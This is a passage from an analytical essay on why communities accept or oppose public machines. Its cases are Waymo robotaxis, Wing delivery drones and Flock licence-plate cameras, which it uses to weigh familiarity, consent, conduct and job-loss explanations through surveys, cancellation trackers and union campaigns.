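People who have ridden in driverless cars differ from those who haven't in ways that could explain their greater comfort. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in early 2026. People aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden in a driverless car as people aged 65 or over, and the richest households were nearly four times as likely as the poorest. Younger, richer and better-educated people were also more comfortable with the cars in general. Past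 riders were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable walking or cycling near one. This finding is more relevant to bystanders, but it too may reflect who chose to ride rather than the effect of riding.

Familiarity with less advanced automation doesn't seem to help much either. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves under some conditions but need a person ready to take over. He counted how many of nine driver-assistance systems, such as lane keeping and automatic braking, each driver had used. This number only weakly predicted whether they wanted such a car. Expected usefulness, enjoyment and the approval of people important to them all mattered more. The drivers were considering a car for themselves, so the finding may not apply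 to pedestrians who encounter other people's cars.

### The drone survey in Christiansburg

The strongest support found in any community that has lived with one of these machines comes from Christiansburg, a Virginia town of 22,000 people where Wing began delivering to homes by drone in 2019. In late 2020, researchers at Virginia Tech sent residents a postcard with a link to a survey. Of the more than 800 people who replied, 87 per cent liked the idea of drone delivery, and 89 per cent had used the service or said they were likely to. In earlier American surveys of people who had almost certainly never had a drone delivery, support was about 50 per cent.

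Virginia Tech disclosed that Wing helped pay to develop and distribute the survey, and that the university's drone test centre had helped Wing launch the service. The university paid for the analysis. The mix of people who replied is a bigger concern than the funding, because the postcard had a picture of Wing's drone on the front and customers may have been keener than other residents to answer 20 questions about it.

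If supporters were three times as likely as everyone else to reply to the survey, 87 per cent support among the replies would mean about 69 per cent support in Christiansburg. For the town to be evenly split, supporters would have to have been nearly seven times as likely to reply. A gap that large seems unlikely, particularly since angry people answer surveys too. So a majority of the town probably did like the drones, but the 87 per cent figure is doubtful.

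The comparison with other surveys also overstates the effect of experience. In many of those surveys, people rated their concern about a list of possible problems, which may have made them more negative. The Christiansburg researchers avoided this by asking open questions about good and bad points, so some of the difference between 50 and 87 per cent must come from the wording. Nobody surveyed the town before the flights began, so residents' earlier views are unknown.

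The pandemic also helped Wing, which delivered library books and worked with more local businesses during that time. In a survey, 58 per cent of respondents said their opinion of drone delivery had improved since the pandemic began. Residents could become familiar with the benefits of the drones, and not just the noise, because they could see a neighbour's child receive chalk and crackers or a favourite café keep selling coffee.

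Residents of Bonython, in Canberra, also lived with Wing's drones for months, and when a local politician questioned some of them, most were opposed. The drones there were an older, louder model. Residents also had little say beforehand, whereas in Christiansburg Wing and the test centre talked to thousands of people before the first flight. Wing had turned away most of the people who signed up for the Bonython trial, so many residents who wanted to use the service heard the drones but got no deliveries. Wing's drones became familiar in both places, so familiarity can't explain why the reception was so different.

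### When exposure makes opposition worse

Some people see a lot of a machine and like it less. Ride-hailing drivers probably meet more robotaxis than anyone else in San Francisco. One woman who had driven for Uber and Lyft for 12 years said she now worked 12 hours a day to make ends meet, and sometimes waited half an hour for a fare while three Waymos sat nearby. She and other drivers called for the cars to be removed, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Every robotaxi she sees reminds her of lost income, so further exposure is unlikely to win her over.

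Exposure also gives people more chances to see a machine fail. In Chicago, opposition to delivery robots grew as the fleets expanded. In autumn 2025, a few months after GrowSF's favourable poll, a Waymo robotaxi killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. A city supervisor then called for legislation to let voters decide whether robotaxis could operate locally, KQED reported.

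A more serious failure followed on 20 December, when a power cut disabled traffic signals and hundreds of Waymo's cars stopped in junctions. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. So many requests came in at once that the workers couldn't keep up. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo admitted it had not performed well. It has since updated its software and says it now keeps a line open during large events.

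Years of sharing the road with Waymo cars had not prepared residents for this kind of failure, because it doesn't show up in normal driving. Cars that run the same software and depend on the same support centre can all stop together, whereas human drivers make mistakes at different times and places. People used to a machine's everyday behaviour may therefore still know little about how badly it can fail.

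The power cut does not seem to have turned most of the city against robotaxis. In a Chronicle poll the following year, voters who called the cars a good thing still outnumbered those with a negative view by more than two to one. National support in YouGov's polls also rose over a period that included both the cat's death and the power cut. But nobody asked San Franciscans the same question shortly before and after the power cut, so the size of any drop in support for Waymo is unknown.

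Officials who like the cars have become more demanding. Lurie asked Waymo to take its cars off the streets during the power cut, and in July 2026 he backed a proposal for federal rules that would require robotaxi companies to run live emergency hotlines and quickly honour first responders' requests to keep cars out of an area, according to GrowSF. The city can't impose such rules because the state issues the permits. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, has proposed that companies earn permission in five stages. Each stage would depend on measures such as collisions, unplanned stops and interference with emergency crews, so a company could not rely on the public getting used to its failures.

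### Following the same people

For all these polls, pollsters either interviewed different people each time or interviewed people only once. The best test of the effect of familiarity would be to interview the same residents before a machine arrives and after they have lived with it, along with residents of a similar town that never gets one.

*Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) surveyed participants before and after a ride in an autonomous shuttle, asking them to answer the same questions as riders, as drivers and as pedestrians sharing the road with it. An unsatisfactory ride could make their attitudes worse. The effect of exposure therefore depended on what people experienced, much as the conduct explanation predicts. However, a single ride is weak evidence of how attitudes change over years of living near a machine, and actual pedestrians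 don't feel how hard the shuttle brakes.

The Michigan study followed wind-farm neighbours for two years, and their average attitude hardly changed. Neither study gives any reason to expect opposition to fade with time alone.

Toronto would be a good place to test whether opposition fades as people get used to the machines. A November 2026 poll found that residents were willing to let Waymo test its cars there only with a human driver behind the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). Researchers who recruited a panel now could find out which residents change their minds if driverless service begins, and whether those people had ridden in the cars or only walked past them.

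### Conditions under which exposure seems to help

In San Francisco and Christiansburg, where opinion was most favourable, bystanders could become customers and could see what the machine was good for, such as a dependable ride home or a delivery during a pandemic. Bonython lacked both conditions. San Francisco's worst-regarded fleet had also gone, so people there were getting used to something better than what they had first objected to. Three places are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, and the factors may not be enough. In Los Angeles, anyone in Waymo's area can hail a car, but only 5 per cent of county residents had used a driverless service in the past year, and few thought the cars safe.

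Experience may also change some opinions but not others. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, people who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport and to support public investment in it. But three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were as likely to think so as those who hadn't.

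## Why towns cancel licence-plate cameras that bother no one on the street

Licence-plate cameras are a good test of the consent explanation because they give passers-by little else to object to. A camera on a pole makes no noise, never moves and blocks nobody's way. Yet hundreds of American towns and counties ended their camera contracts in 2025 and 2026, nearly all with one company, Flock Safety of Atlanta. The cancellations suggest that people object to more than what machines do in the street.

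The cameras sometimes harm a driver directly, when the system mistakes an innocent car for a wanted one. Plymouth cancelled its contract after its cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist, who described the incident in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026). An audit in Los Angeles found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen (The Record, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*). But few of the towns that cancelled gave such errors as their reason, and most talked instead about who could see the data.

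### From a photograph to a national search

A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing car. Software reads the plate and records the car's make, model and colour, along with the time and place. It compares the plate with a "hot list" of vehicles that police are looking for, and alerts officers if it finds a match. The system also stores the data on cars that don't match, including the movements of drivers nobody suspects of anything.

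Police can later search these records by plate or description, including records from far beyond their own town. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) explains that Flock runs a national network through which agencies search one another's cameras. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who is investigating the company, said the network has more than 120,000 cameras that scan over 20 billion vehicles a month, which works out to roughly 5,500 scans per camera per day.

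A search that combines reads from many cameras can show where a car has been over days or weeks. A Flock spokesperson told Fortune that the technology only shows a plate in one place at one moment, which is true of a single read.

In August 2026 Pflugerville, Texas, cancelled its contract for Flock licence-plate cameras after a resident found that 459 outside agencies had run 1.6 million searches of them (Petrovich (2026), in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). A single nationwide search adds an entry to the log of every town it covers, so few of those officers can have been interested in Pflugerville itself. Still, residents had agreed to cameras for their own police and discovered that hundreds of other agencies could search their data.

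### Contextual integrity and a single plate read

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004, partly to explain why people object to some uses of information that was never secret. She describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Each setting has norms about which combinations are acceptable. A patient expects her doctor to know about her illness, but if the doctor tells the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms have changed and the flow breaks a norm.

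The same camera can produce two very different flows.

| Part of the flow | Local police look for a stolen car | A distant agency searches the town's records |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The town's own camera system | The town's system, perhaps without officials knowing |
| Recipient | The town's police | Police in another state, or a federal agency they are helping |
| Subject | The driver of a listed car | Any driver whose car fits the search |
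| Type of information | The car has just passed | Where the car has been over a period of weeks |
| Terms of transfer | The town's policy | A reason typed in by the officer who searches |

Much of the trouble came from the terms on which towns shared camera data with other agencies. Hutto, Texas, stopped using the cameras because partner agencies that searched its data were "not bound" by its police department's policies, according to a database kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers.

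Police reasonably reply that governments put plates on cars so that officers can identify them in public. Nissenbaum's theory can account for this, because the norms about plates developed when an officer had to be there to read one and nobody could look up last Tuesday's traffic from another state. But she accepts that a new flow of information can breach an established norm and still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Someone who gives great weight to catching murderers may conclude that the cameras meet that test, so the theory is more useful for identifying the disagreement than for resolving it.

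It also helps explain why opposition crosses party lines. Texas sheriff's deputies searched the network for a woman who had had an abortion, and federal agents reportedly used the cameras to identify people at a gun show. Left-wing and right-wing drivers can each think of someone they would not want to have records of their movements. Lago Vista, a Texas community that Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously to end its contract, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*.

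### How the cancellations spread

At least 30 places cancelled contracts for licence-plate cameras or switched the cameras off between the start of 2025 and February 2026, Michigan Public reported. Much of this happened in the last three months of that period, as the Trump administration's immigration crackdown intensified. Several of the places were liberal college towns.

Cancellations sped up in August 2026, when Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counted 90 jurisdictions that ended contracts, four times as many as in July. Its total since 2021 reached 214, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). A Washington Post investigation that month found that authorities had accused, charged or convicted more than 50 officers of misusing plate readers, in some cases to track former partners. On 28 August the governor of Texas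 blocked state agencies from funding Flock cameras, and three days later Florida barred plate readers from state highways. Both measures came too late to explain most of August's cancellations, but they prompted more in September.

Cancellations may also cause further cancellations, because Flock's cameras are more useful to a town when other towns have them. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said in October that the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. A council that sees its neighbours withdraw also learns that withdrawing is politically safe.

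San Diego's council voted 7–0 on 16 November to end its use of Flock's licence-plate cameras. The city appears to be the largest to have switched off such a network. On 2 December Flock announced it was cutting 391 jobs, about 28 per cent of its workforce, after growing more slowly than it had expected (ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce* (2026)).

People who count cancellations get different totals because they count different things.

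| Tracker | Total | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Justice | 214 | 2021 to August 2026 | Flock contracts that governments and other institutions ended, suspended or did not renew |
| Institute for Justice | 284 | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | Local governments that cancelled or did not renew with any supplier, leaving out pauses and changes of supplier |
| DeFlock | More than 90 | To 26 August 2026 | Cities that moved to cancel or reject Flock contracts |

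Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also says that its dates are approximate, because they mark a vote, an announcement or a news report rather than the day the cameras stopped operating. All three organisations oppose the cameras or the way police use them, so they have a reason to record cancellations thoroughly but no reason to record renewals.

Even an accurate list of cancellations would overstate the number of separate decisions to reject surveillance. One joint statement by Wisconsin agencies accounts for five entries in the Institute for Justice's database, which also lists Newport, Kentucky, twice. Four Florida counties appear because the state revoked permits. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and another Minnesota county dropped its cameras after thieves stole half of them.

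Many councils kept their cameras. Carrollton, Texas, kept 82 despite residents' concerns (Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *It's the best tool we have*). Jefferson City, Missouri, renewed its agreement with Flock for 21 cameras in August, with one vote against (Kaminski (2026), in *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use*). In November, the council in nearby Columbia voted 5–2 not to renew its contract after dozens of residents spoke against Flock at a public hearing (Matos (2026), in *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). Nobody has published a count of councils that debated the cameras and kept them, so the share that rejected them is unknown.

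### Flock's defence

Flock says that in 2026 new city partnerships have outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one. It made the claim before the autumn's cancellations and did not disclose the number of new customers. Secure Justice had counted 165 terminations in the year to late August. If Flock counted losses the same way, it would have needed about 1,650 new partnerships. That is a large number for a company that says it serves a little over 5,000 communities, so Flock may well have counted fewer losses. The ratio also gives every contract equal weight, although San Diego's covered 500 cameras and a new customer may have only a handful. December's job cuts suggest that growth fell short of Flock's plans but don't show that the company was shrinking.

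Towns that cancel their cameras probably lose a useful tool for solving crimes. Flock says its cameras helped with about a million police investigations in a year and helped find about 10,000 missing people, but these figures count cases in which police used the system, including those they would have solved without it. Individual cases are more persuasive. The cameras helped police locate the body of the suspect in the Brown University shooting of December 2025. Austin let its contract expire in June 2025. The following May, its Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree more quickly.

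In August 2026 Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, made its misuse-detection tool compulsory and required officers to enter a case code before searching. It had already added filters to block searches about immigration or reproductive healthcare where state law forbids them, and a menu that requires officers to choose a type of offence. In December it promised to release another product to combat misuse within weeks, but did not explain how it would work.

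Storing data for less time limits what anyone can learn about a driver, whatever their motive for searching. The other measures depend more on officers' honesty. Susie O'Hara, a councillor in Santa Cruz, California, worried that an officer carrying out an immigration search could pick a more "palatable" offence from the menu. Audits can catch some of these searches, but they take work and raise false alarms. When the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches, it flagged 85, and some of those turned out to be legitimate.

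### Function, vendor or control

People might oppose the cameras because they don't want police to record everyone's movements, because they distrust Flock, or because the town can't control what happens to its data. Whether a town replaces the cameras, and with what, helps distinguish these objections.

Mountain View, California, is the clearest case of a city losing control of its camera data. The council had agreed to a pilot that the police chief, Michael Canfield, had designed to rule out sharing data with other states or for immigration enforcement. An audit then found that the system had not enforced those limits and that federal agencies had accessed the city's data (Lee, in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*). The city shut down all 30 cameras, and days later, in February 2026, the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

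Flock told NPR that each customer has "sole authority" over data sharing. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had already admitted that the company had not created separate permissions to make federal users comply with local rules. The City of Berkeley (2026) police oversight board noted that an Illinois state audit found Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection search the state's plate data.

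Some towns couldn't control the cameras. After Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed its 16 cameras, Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge because nobody had cancelled an old work order. The City of Cambridge (2025) called this a "material breach of our trust" and ended the contract. In Eugene, Oregon, police learned from a member of the public that Flock had reactivated a camera the police had ordered shut down.

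Denver's response suggests that a city that loses control of its plate data may still want plate readers. It dropped Flock in February 2026 after intense backlash, then hired Axon, another police-technology company, to run its plate readers under new rules on storing data and sharing it with federal authorities. Other towns went further in their decisions about a replacement.

| Place | Flock's cameras | Replacement | Main objection this suggests |
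|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, Colorado | Dropped | Hired Axon under new rules | Vendor or control |
| Reno, Nevada | Dropped | Approved an eight-year deal with Axon, 5–2 | Vendor |
| Fitchburg, Wisconsin | Chose not to renew for 2027 | Told police to find a provider that gives more control | Control |
| Albany, California | Let the contract lapse | Rejected a smaller Motorola system | Function |
| Englewood, Colorado | Cancelled | Rejected Axon | Function |
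| Tempe, Arizona | Cancelled | Will not seek another vendor | Function |
| Dunwoody, Georgia | Kept | None needed | Control, which new terms resolved |

*Flock is out in Reno* (Heath, 2026) and *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reported the decisions in Reno and Albany. The Institute for Justice's list of 284 entries leaves out towns that switched vendors. Those towns are the most likely to have objected only to the vendor, so the list can't show how common each objection is.

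Tempe is the strongest evidence that better safeguards may not be enough. Its monthly audits had found no misuse, and it had already stopped sharing data automatically and opened a public transparency website. Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped the police but that "the risk of misuse is too great" (Gioino, 2026, in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). In Flagstaff, also in Arizona, police took the city's data out of the state and national networks, shared it with only two local agencies and halved the storage period to 14 days. Residents' objections still dominated a council meeting, and Mayor Becky Daggett, who had hoped that guardrails would work, concluded that the community had lost trust in Flock. Opponents may have objected to what the cameras do, or they may have doubted that the new settings would hold, which was reasonable after what happened in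 Mountain View.

Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta with 51,000 residents, kept its cameras. The council twice delayed renewal over concerns about security, privacy and Flock employees' access to private cameras, and approved it only after negotiating more safeguards. The city seems to have got better terms because it could refuse. But it also had an unusually concrete reason to keep the cameras, since 85 per cent of its crime happens in its commercial core and Mayor Lynn Deutsch blames shoplifting for store closures and hundreds of lost jobs.

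How police use the cameras also affects support for them. In June 2026 a majority of San Diego's councillors voted to keep Flock. In November news broke that police had allegedly used it to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Councillor Raul Campillo, who had supported the cameras, withdrew his support the same day (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026). Misuse doesn't always have this effect. Oklahoma City renewed its contract 5–3 after police disclosed two cases of misuse (Frank, *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*, 2026), although the council imposed new oversight for the first time (Smothers, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*, 2026).

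Officials seem to object most often to losing control, while many campaigners reject the cameras' function outright. When Flock announced its August safeguards, DeFlock replied that it wanted the cameras removed, not guardrails or regulations. This difference can be hard to see in officials' statements, because a police chief can cite lost public trust as the reason for taking the cameras down without saying whether using them was wrong.

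The consent explanation fits these cases better than the conduct or familiarity explanations. Dunwoody has had cameras since 2019, and elsewhere opposition grew as people learned more about cameras that had been there for years. The distribution explanation is harder to rule out. San Diego councillor Stephen Whitburn turned against Flock because immigrant families feared that the cameras were helping federal agents find them. Those families bear far more of the risk than other drivers, and asking their permission would not reduce that risk.

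### When a new use exposes an old system

In February 2026 Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, ran a Super Bowl advertisement for its Search Party feature. The owner of a lost dog uploads a photograph, and software searches for the dog using nearby cameras in participating homes. Many viewers found it creepy. The cameras were already on people's porches, but the advertisement showed that software could search them together, and viewers realized it might search for a person as easily as a dog.

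Ring had announced a partnership with Flock in October 2025 that would have made it easier for police to request footage from home cameras. The companies cancelled it after the advertisement. Both said the work would have taken too many resources, and Flock said the cancellation had nothing to do with the advertisement. Ring said the integration never went live and no videos were shared.

Flagstaff and Eugene cancelled in December and Santa Cruz on 13 January, before Ring cut ties with Flock, although *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) describes them as following Ring's example. Ring's advertisement may have made more people wary of Flock, but it can't have caused those votes.

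San Diego had an earlier and more serious surprise. About ten years ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its sustainability department promoted as a source of traffic and parking data. Police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting. Residents asked who else had access, and by late summer 2020 the whole system was off (PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026)). Footage that people associated with parking had started going to detectives, although the cameras were the same. The campaigners who organised against the streetlights later helped to defeat Flock as well.

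### Experiments on who watches and why

Survey experiments can reach people who would never speak at a council meeting. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues (2023) gave 4,200 people descriptions of police using AI. The descriptions randomly varied whether the user was a local sheriff or the FBI, whether the tool targeted the public or looked for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency had the resources and expertise to run it. People clearly preferred local to national use. The tool's target had a weaker effect that depended more on people's politics, and the agency's competence made no detectable difference. This supports the view that it matters who receives the data, and suggests that a company won't win over many opponents by showing that police are well trained.

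Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum tested contextual integrity more directly in *What Is It About Location?* (2020), which asked people to judge short descriptions of location tracking. Tracking someone's presence at places such as home, work and shops violated people's expectations even without GPS coordinates. Plate readers don't collect GPS data from cars either, but one outside a clinic still records that a car was there.

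These experiments show that people care who does the watching and what it reveals. They didn't test whether people accept the same camera more readily when a council has asked them first, as the consent explanation predicts. Participants also judged imagined cases, whereas Mountain View residents were reacting to a broken promise. A researcher could test the consent explanation by describing identical plate readers and varying only whether residents could have refused them.

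### Whether approval laws change the outcome

Since 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union has promoted local laws that require a public hearing and a council vote before police acquire surveillance technology. About two dozen cities and counties have passed such a law. These laws put procedural fairness into practice by letting residents speak and their representatives refuse the technology.

San Diego passed such a law in 2022, after the dispute over its streetlights. The council still approved Flock's cameras in 2023 and supported them several times afterwards, but the law required a yearly review at which councillors could change or cancel their approval. The 2026 review was due in December, but the council president moved it to November when news of the alleged misuse broke. Mayor Todd Gloria, who had defended the cameras in October, promised not to veto the result. He said the city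 had some of the strongest safeguards in the country but that "safeguards alone are not enough".

The yearly review gave opponents a fixed date to organise around and made supporters defend the cameras repeatedly. But councils can cancel contracts without an approval law, and most places in the Institute for Justice's database must have done so, because they outnumber such laws by more than ten to one. In many smaller places, a sheriff or police chief simply announced the end of the programme.

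Approval laws also depend on officials understanding what they are asking councillors to approve. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's law and those of five other cities in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019) and found that, in notable cases, government employees had not recognised that the surveillance tools they were describing relied on algorithms. A council could similarly approve a camera without realising that it was joining a national network.

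There is therefore little evidence that these laws change decisions. Cities that pass them tend to have organised privacy campaigners already, and the campaigners may influence a later cancellation more than the law does. Some cities have adopted approval rules only because of the dispute over plate readers. Los Angeles's police commission decided in July 2026 to require public input and its own vote on any new contract. Alexandria, Virginia, cancelled its contract in October and then took up rules for any future surveillance technology (Belmore (2026), in *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*). El Paso's council shut down 150 cameras in September and barred city officials from installing more without its approval.

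## Would a well-behaved machine still be opposed

In September 2026 four Minneapolis councillors proposed requiring every robotaxi in the city to carry a licensed driver who is within reach of the controls and paid at least the minimum wage. Councillor Robin Wonsley said the measure was about public safety and "protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation". Hughes (2026) thinks jobs were the bigger motive (*Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*), and the measure's name, Workers Drive Minneapolis, supports that reading. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*).

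Proposals like this one help test the distribution explanation. A good enough safety record should persuade people to drop the demand for a human driver if their main objection is to how robotaxis drive, but not if it is to drivers losing work.

### How safe the cars are

By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Seven of their crashes injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers.

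Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for those that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 74 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently found a similar result when it examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't disclose how far their cars drive.

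These figures leave out problems that don't involve a collision. San Francisco's fire chief said in 2023 that her department had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis in little more than a year (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Cars had run over hoses, blocked fire engines and driven into active fire scenes. Hughes lists similar problems in 2026, including Waymos that passed stopped school buses. The cars are much safer than human drivers but not yet reliably well behaved, so some opponents may still be objecting to how they drive.

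### What the unions want

In October 2025, members of the Teamsters union and grassroots organisers in Boston formed a coalition against robotaxis, Wilkins reported. Tom Mari, the local Teamsters president, called driverless vehicles a threat to public safety, communities and drivers' livelihoods. Four months earlier, the Teamsters (2025) had urged Massachusetts lawmakers to require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle.

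Boston councillors proposed a similar rule. Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reports that their ordinance would keep robotaxis off the streets until the city had studied the effect on ride-hailing drivers' jobs. It would then require a human operator in each car, even if the study found that no drivers would lose work. Councillor Enrique Pepén said his main concern was "the loss of jobs and livelihoods", according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*. His colleague Julia Mejia objected to Waymo calling its software a driver.

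Labour leaders usually raise safety and job losses together. Darlene Lombos, who leads the Greater Boston Labor Council, said that "the tech is not there" and that driverless vehicles would displace about 70,000 app-based drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters, according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). Better technology would answer her first objection but make the second more pressing.

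Her figure for app-based drivers assumes that all of them lose their work, which is unlikely to happen soon. Rogelberg cites a Goldman Sachs projection that robotaxis will have about 8 per cent of the American ride-hailing market by 2030. If Massachusetts matched that share and every robotaxi trip replaced a human driver's, drivers would lose work equal to that of about 5,600 of the 70,000 drivers. Drivers in central Boston would probably lose more than those elsewhere.

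San Francisco drivers told reporters about lost fares, but KTVU reported that they and the Teamsters cited public safety when they called for driverless cars to be removed. Unions have reason to lead with safety even if their members worry more about pay, because safety affects everyone on the street and only some residents drive for a living.

### Why better driving can make drivers angrier

Making robotaxis safer, more polite and more reliable should calm pedestrians, but it may increase opposition among human drivers because better robotaxis take more of their customers. Passengers who get stranded in a clumsy one will book a human driver next time. Waymo completed about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If a full-time driver makes 80 trips a week, that is the work of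 about 4,500 drivers. The loss to drivers is smaller than that, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or not travelled.

Better driving also does not reduce the traffic from empty robotaxis, and Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Waymo (2026) replies that its cars prevent injuries and says at least 841 people have avoided one. The number is an estimate of how many more injury crashes human drivers would have had, so nobody can identify these people, and they can't speak at a council hearing as drivers who have lost fares can. A council that listens only to the people at the hearing may therefore give too little weight to safety. But even if the cars prevent injuries, it doesn't follow that drivers should lose income to protect everyone else. A city could admit the cars and compensate the drivers.

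Speaking to what MASSterList describes as an industry-friendly audience, John Moavenzadeh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that taxi drivers protested against Uber twelve years ago and that Uber drivers now protest against robotaxis. He was pointing out the irony, but the example also supports the distribution explanation. Uber's cars had human drivers, so the taxi drivers were not objecting to a machine's behaviour or strangeness.

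### Where organised drivers have won

In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal that would have let robotaxis expand beyond New York City. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports and which wants a statewide ban, had opposed the proposal. Streetsblog Empire State reported that street-safety advocates were also sceptical, so the unions' opposition may not fully explain the withdrawal. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city itself to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions.

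In response, a Waymo-backed advocacy group began campaigning for driverless cars in September, with several former officials and a message about traffic safety (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). Lobbying money alone had not been enough. Uber and Waymo spent over $15 million lobbying the state in the first half of the year (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*). But an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to insurance accounted for $12.7 million of that, so the total greatly overstates the spending on robotaxis.

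In Massachusetts, the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride-hailing after labour leaders met the state's economic development secretary. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) credits the App Drivers Union, which represents the state's 70,000 gig drivers. The drivers could unionise only because voters approved a ballot question in 2024, according to MASSterList. In Illinois, a bill for a robotaxi pilot had stalled by November 2026 as ride-hailing drivers warned of job losses, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports. Unions lost in California, where the governor vetoed a bill they backed to require human drivers in self-driving trucks, although KQED reported that few lawmakers had voted against it.

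A governor who gives way to a union may be responding to its votes rather than to what most residents want. In Massachusetts, unions and most residents may agree, since a poll paid for by a coalition of unions found that three-quarters of voters opposed allowing driverless vehicles. MASSterList reported that safety was a top concern, so even the unions' own poll suggests that a good safety record might win over part of the public.

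Wilkins reported that a national analysis of Pew Research Center data found about 85 per cent of respondents expected driverless cars to cause job losses. People could expect this and still welcome the cars, so the figure doesn't measure how many oppose them because of job losses.

### What voters' politics can tell us

Opinion of self-driving cars in San Francisco follows political lines. Mass Transit carried these results from the Chronicle's 2026 poll of the city's voters.

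| Voters | A good thing | Mixed feelings | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressives | 25% | 43% | 30% |
| Moderates | 54% | 35% | 10% |

The city's former transport chief, Jeffrey Tumlin, thinks progressives are suspicious of any technology that threatens to displace workers. If he is right, many people who don't drive for a living also object to the cars because of jobs. The consultant Brad Templeton suspects the cause is a general mistrust of corporations or a distaste for AI. Both explanations fit the table, which shows voters' opinions of the cars but not their reasons.

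The table also can't establish that more progressives dislike the cars than like them. If about a quarter of the 1,077 respondents were progressives, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 29-point difference in favourable opinion between progressives and moderates is much too large to be due to chance, but some of it may reflect age, sex or education, all of which also affected people's answers.

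A survey experiment could separate the motives. Researchers could describe the same robotaxi to everyone, but randomly vary whether a company or the city's transit agency owns it, and whether local drivers keep their jobs. If progressives objected to the company's cars even when drivers kept their jobs, that would favor Templeton's explanation over Tumlin's.

### Protest, opportunism and play

People sometimes attack machines that are doing nothing wrong. Their reasons vary, and some have little to do with the machine, so these attacks don't necessarily mean that good behaviour can't win acceptance.

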